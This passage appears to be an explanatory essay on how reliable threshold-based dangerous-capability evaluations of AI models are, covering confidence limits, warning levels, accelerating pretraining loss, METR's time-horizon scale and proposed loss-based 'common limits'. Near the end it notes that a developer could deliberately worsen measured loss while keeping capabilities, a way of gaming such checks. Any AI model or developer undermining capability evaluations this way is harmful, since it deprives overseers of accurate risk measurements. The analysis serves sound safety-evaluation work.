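Anthropic's DNA-design test applies a very strict rule of this kind, requiring success on all ten pathogens. A model with a 90% chance of success on each pathogen would meet that standard only 35% of the time. The company's cut-off of 0.80 on its two long virology tasks is fragile because two tasks are far too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.81, the score Mythos 5.1 got on one of them. Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons relied heavily on specialists' reports, and better grading of items would not have removed the need for that judgement.

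### An analogy from manufacturing

Engineers have a similar problem when they approve a production process. The comparison is only an analogy, but the mathematics carries over. A common measure of a process is

C = (distance from the average to the nearer tolerance limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

A high value means that few parts will fall outside the limits. Companies often require a value of at least 1.33, which they estimate from 20 to 50 parts. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, worked out how reliable this rule is. For a large sample, the chance of approval is approximately

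P(approval) = Φ(√n × (C − C₀) / σ)

Here n is the number of parts measured, C is the true value, C₀ is the required value, and σ describes how much the estimate varies. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the process is exactly at the required value, C − C₀ is zero and the chance of approval is 50%, however many parts the engineers measure. Measuring more parts narrows the range of true values where approval is close to a coin toss, but only in proportion to 1/√n. By this formula, a process with a true value of 1.20 has about a one in five chance of approval with a sample of 30 parts. Jiang and Yang also examined 880 dimensions measured in real production and found that values near the requirement were common.

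Something similar could easily happen with AI. If each model is a little better than the last, at least one is likely to come close to any given threshold, and that is where a test is least reliable. (In the 40-item example, a model at exactly 50% reaches the cut-off 56% of the time, because a score of exactly 20 counts.)

The analogy fails in two ways. Jiang and Yang assume a stable process, whereas a developer keeps changing its models. Also, manufacturers want a high value, but a high score on a hazardous-capability test is bad.

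### Acting on the score, its upper limit or a warning level

A developer can respond to this uncertainty by choosing a more cautious rule. The table shows how often the developer would act under each of three rules for the 40-item suite, where the real danger threshold is a true success rate of 50%.

| True success rate | Acts if the score is at least 50% (20 passes) | Acts unless the test rules out a rate of 50% (15 passes) | Acts at a warning level of 30% (12 passes) |
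|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 5% | 28% |
| 35% | 4% | 43% | 79% |
| 45% | 32% | 87% | 98% |
| 50% | 56% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 55% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Under the middle rule, the developer acts if the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 50% or more. With 40 items, 15 passes, a score of 37.5%, are enough to trigger action.

Acting on the score itself causes few false alarms for models well below the threshold. But it misses a model with a true rate of 55% about one time in five, and a model at exactly 50% nearly half the time. Acting on the upper limit cuts those misses to 1% and 4%, but it causes many more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 35% would trigger safeguards 43% of the time, and the developer might then delay a harmless product or block a biologist's legitimate questions.

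The better rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Suppose the developer starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After 15 passes, there is a 5.9% chance that the true rate is 50% or more, and after 14 passes the chance is 3.0%. Acting at 15 passes but not at 14 therefore makes sense if a missed danger is between 16 and 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting only at 20 passes makes sense if the two mistakes are about equally bad, an assumption that is hard to defend for a test of help with biological weapons.

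If a developer required statistically significant evidence that a model is *above* the threshold, the model would need 26 passes to be flagged, and one with a true rate of 55% would go unflagged 87% of the time. This rule would also give developers a reason to use smaller test suites, which are less likely to produce a significant result. Under the upper-limit rule, by contrast, a developer that wants to show its model is safe has to test it properly, because with only five items it could clear the model only if the model failed all five.

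METR recommended a rule of this type in 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether AI agents could cause serious harm by themselves. If the 95% interval around a model's score includes the threshold, the developer should either rerun all the tasks until the interval is below the threshold or treat the model as if it were above the threshold. Repeated testing makes a low result by luck more likely, so the protocol calls for a correction. With a small suite, though, adding new tasks would often help more than repeating the old ones.

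A warning level has a different use, which is to flag a model that is still below the danger threshold, because the next model could be considerably better. Sampling error shrinks as a suite grows, so with 400 items the upper-limit rule would trigger at a score of 46% and would almost never do so for a model at 35%. A warning level of 30% would still flag that model 98% of the time. Because it would trigger so often, the response has to be something a developer can do repeatedly, such as running a larger test or preparing safeguards. If reaching the warning level meant blocking a release, developers would have a strong reason to set it too high.

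### When progress speeds up between tests

A warning level only works if the developer tests again before a model gets from that level to the danger threshold. How long that takes depends on the pace of progress, which can change. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports it as "log-perplexity", another name for the average loss per token, measured on code from OpenAI that the company kept out of training.

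In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR then fitted two connected straight lines to these results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Suppose a dangerous ability becomes usable at a certain loss, and a developer's newest model is still 0.05 above it. At the older pace, the developer's models would take more than two years to reach that loss, so testing every six months would give the developer four more chances to notice the danger approaching. At the newer pace, the models would take less than four months and could reach it before the next test. Two tests six months apart would then show a safe model followed by a dangerous one, even though the loss fell steadily and no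 ability had to appear abruptly.

A developer can allow for this when it sets the warning level:

warning level = danger threshold − (growth per month × months between tests) − margin for sampling error

In the 40-item example, the margin for sampling error is about 13 points. If scores rise by one point a month and the developer tests every six months, the warning level should be 50 − 6 − 13, or 31%. If scores rise three times as fast, the developer should lower the warning level to 19%, or keep it at 31% and test every two months. These growth rates are invented, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss wouldn't necessarily mean a sevenfold acceleration in test scores. The formula also depends on the future growth rate, and a developer who had estimated it from OpenAI's results up to the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong.

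People disagree about what caused the change. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and several larger training runs within a few months. If so, the fast progress could be a one-time catch-up. That would matter for setting the next warning level, but it wouldn't have helped a developer whose safety margin ran out in the meantime.

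Part of the break may also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that the test set is small, as OpenAI admits.

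OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, do not depart from theirs. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Epoch AI found a similar disagreement when it looked for an earlier acceleration, around the time developers began training models to reason in writing. Growth sped up on three of its four measures, but the fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks, followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that this test may have missed the change because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A developer should therefore estimate the growth rate on the test it uses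 for its threshold, because scores on a general index or another test may be growing at a different rate.

### Fixed thresholds or a continuous scale?

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that a company that announces one before training a model can't easily decide afterwards that a higher score is acceptable. Outsiders can also check whether the company kept its word. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit on risk lets people see when a company weakens its standards. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise if it had promised only to keep risk "acceptable".

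A fixed threshold can account for uncertainty if the developer commits in advance to the number of test items, the token budget and the confidence level, as well as the cut-off. The result would be as easy to check as a comparison of two numbers, and much harder to influence by running a weak test.

A developer that knows only that its model hasn't crossed the danger threshold can't tell whether it has two years to prepare or two months. For this reason, METR argued in its 2024 protocol for a continuous and "evenly-spaced" measure of dangerous capability. Such a measure would let a developer forecast its next model's capability and state its safety margin as a number.

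METR's version sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level after that covers tasks four times as long, up to 256 hours. The tester averages the model's success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total L. The final score, in hours, is

H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's example models succeeds on every task at level 0, then on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the next four levels, and on none of the longest. These success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a score of 1.7 hours. Because every level has the same weight, adding tasks to one level doesn't change a model's expected score, so a developer can improve the suite without moving its thresholds.

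METR still needed a threshold, and it suggested one hour as a very conservative starting point. A model scoring below that, it suggested, was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk above 0.1%, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. The example model scores above one hour, but perhaps only by luck. A continuous scale makes this uncertainty easier to see but doesn't reduce it. If each level had six independent tasks, 42 in total, the 95% interval for the model's score would run from about 0.7 to 3.9 hours.

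A single score can also hide the results that matter most. Another of METR's examples scores 8.2 hours but fails every task longer than 16 hours. A third scores only 2.8 hours because it is unreliable on short tasks, but it succeeds at 20% of month-long tasks. An attacker who can try repeatedly might well prefer the model with the lower score. A developer would need a separate limit for success on the most dangerous tasks, regardless of the overall score. METR also acknowledged that human time isn't a great measure of difficulty or danger, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the score rises smoothly with scale.

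Pachocki's 2026 proposal combines a continuous measure, loss, with fixed limits. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass one until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A limit in that range would be a general precaution, because nobody can say which dangerous ability, if any, it corresponds to.

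Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 145, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.69, and only the second company would appear to have reached Pachocki's range. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and it is, for instance by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. A commenter on the same post raised the harder problem that a developer could probably make its measured loss worse on purpose while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

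Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

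In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov uses reasoning models with publicly available weights to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He estimates that capability scores among models with the same loss rose about half as fast as they did among the leading open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. He warns that the result may not hold for the largest companies' models. If it does, a limit on loss would at best halve the speed of progress, and models within the limit could still cross a danger threshold for hacking or biology.
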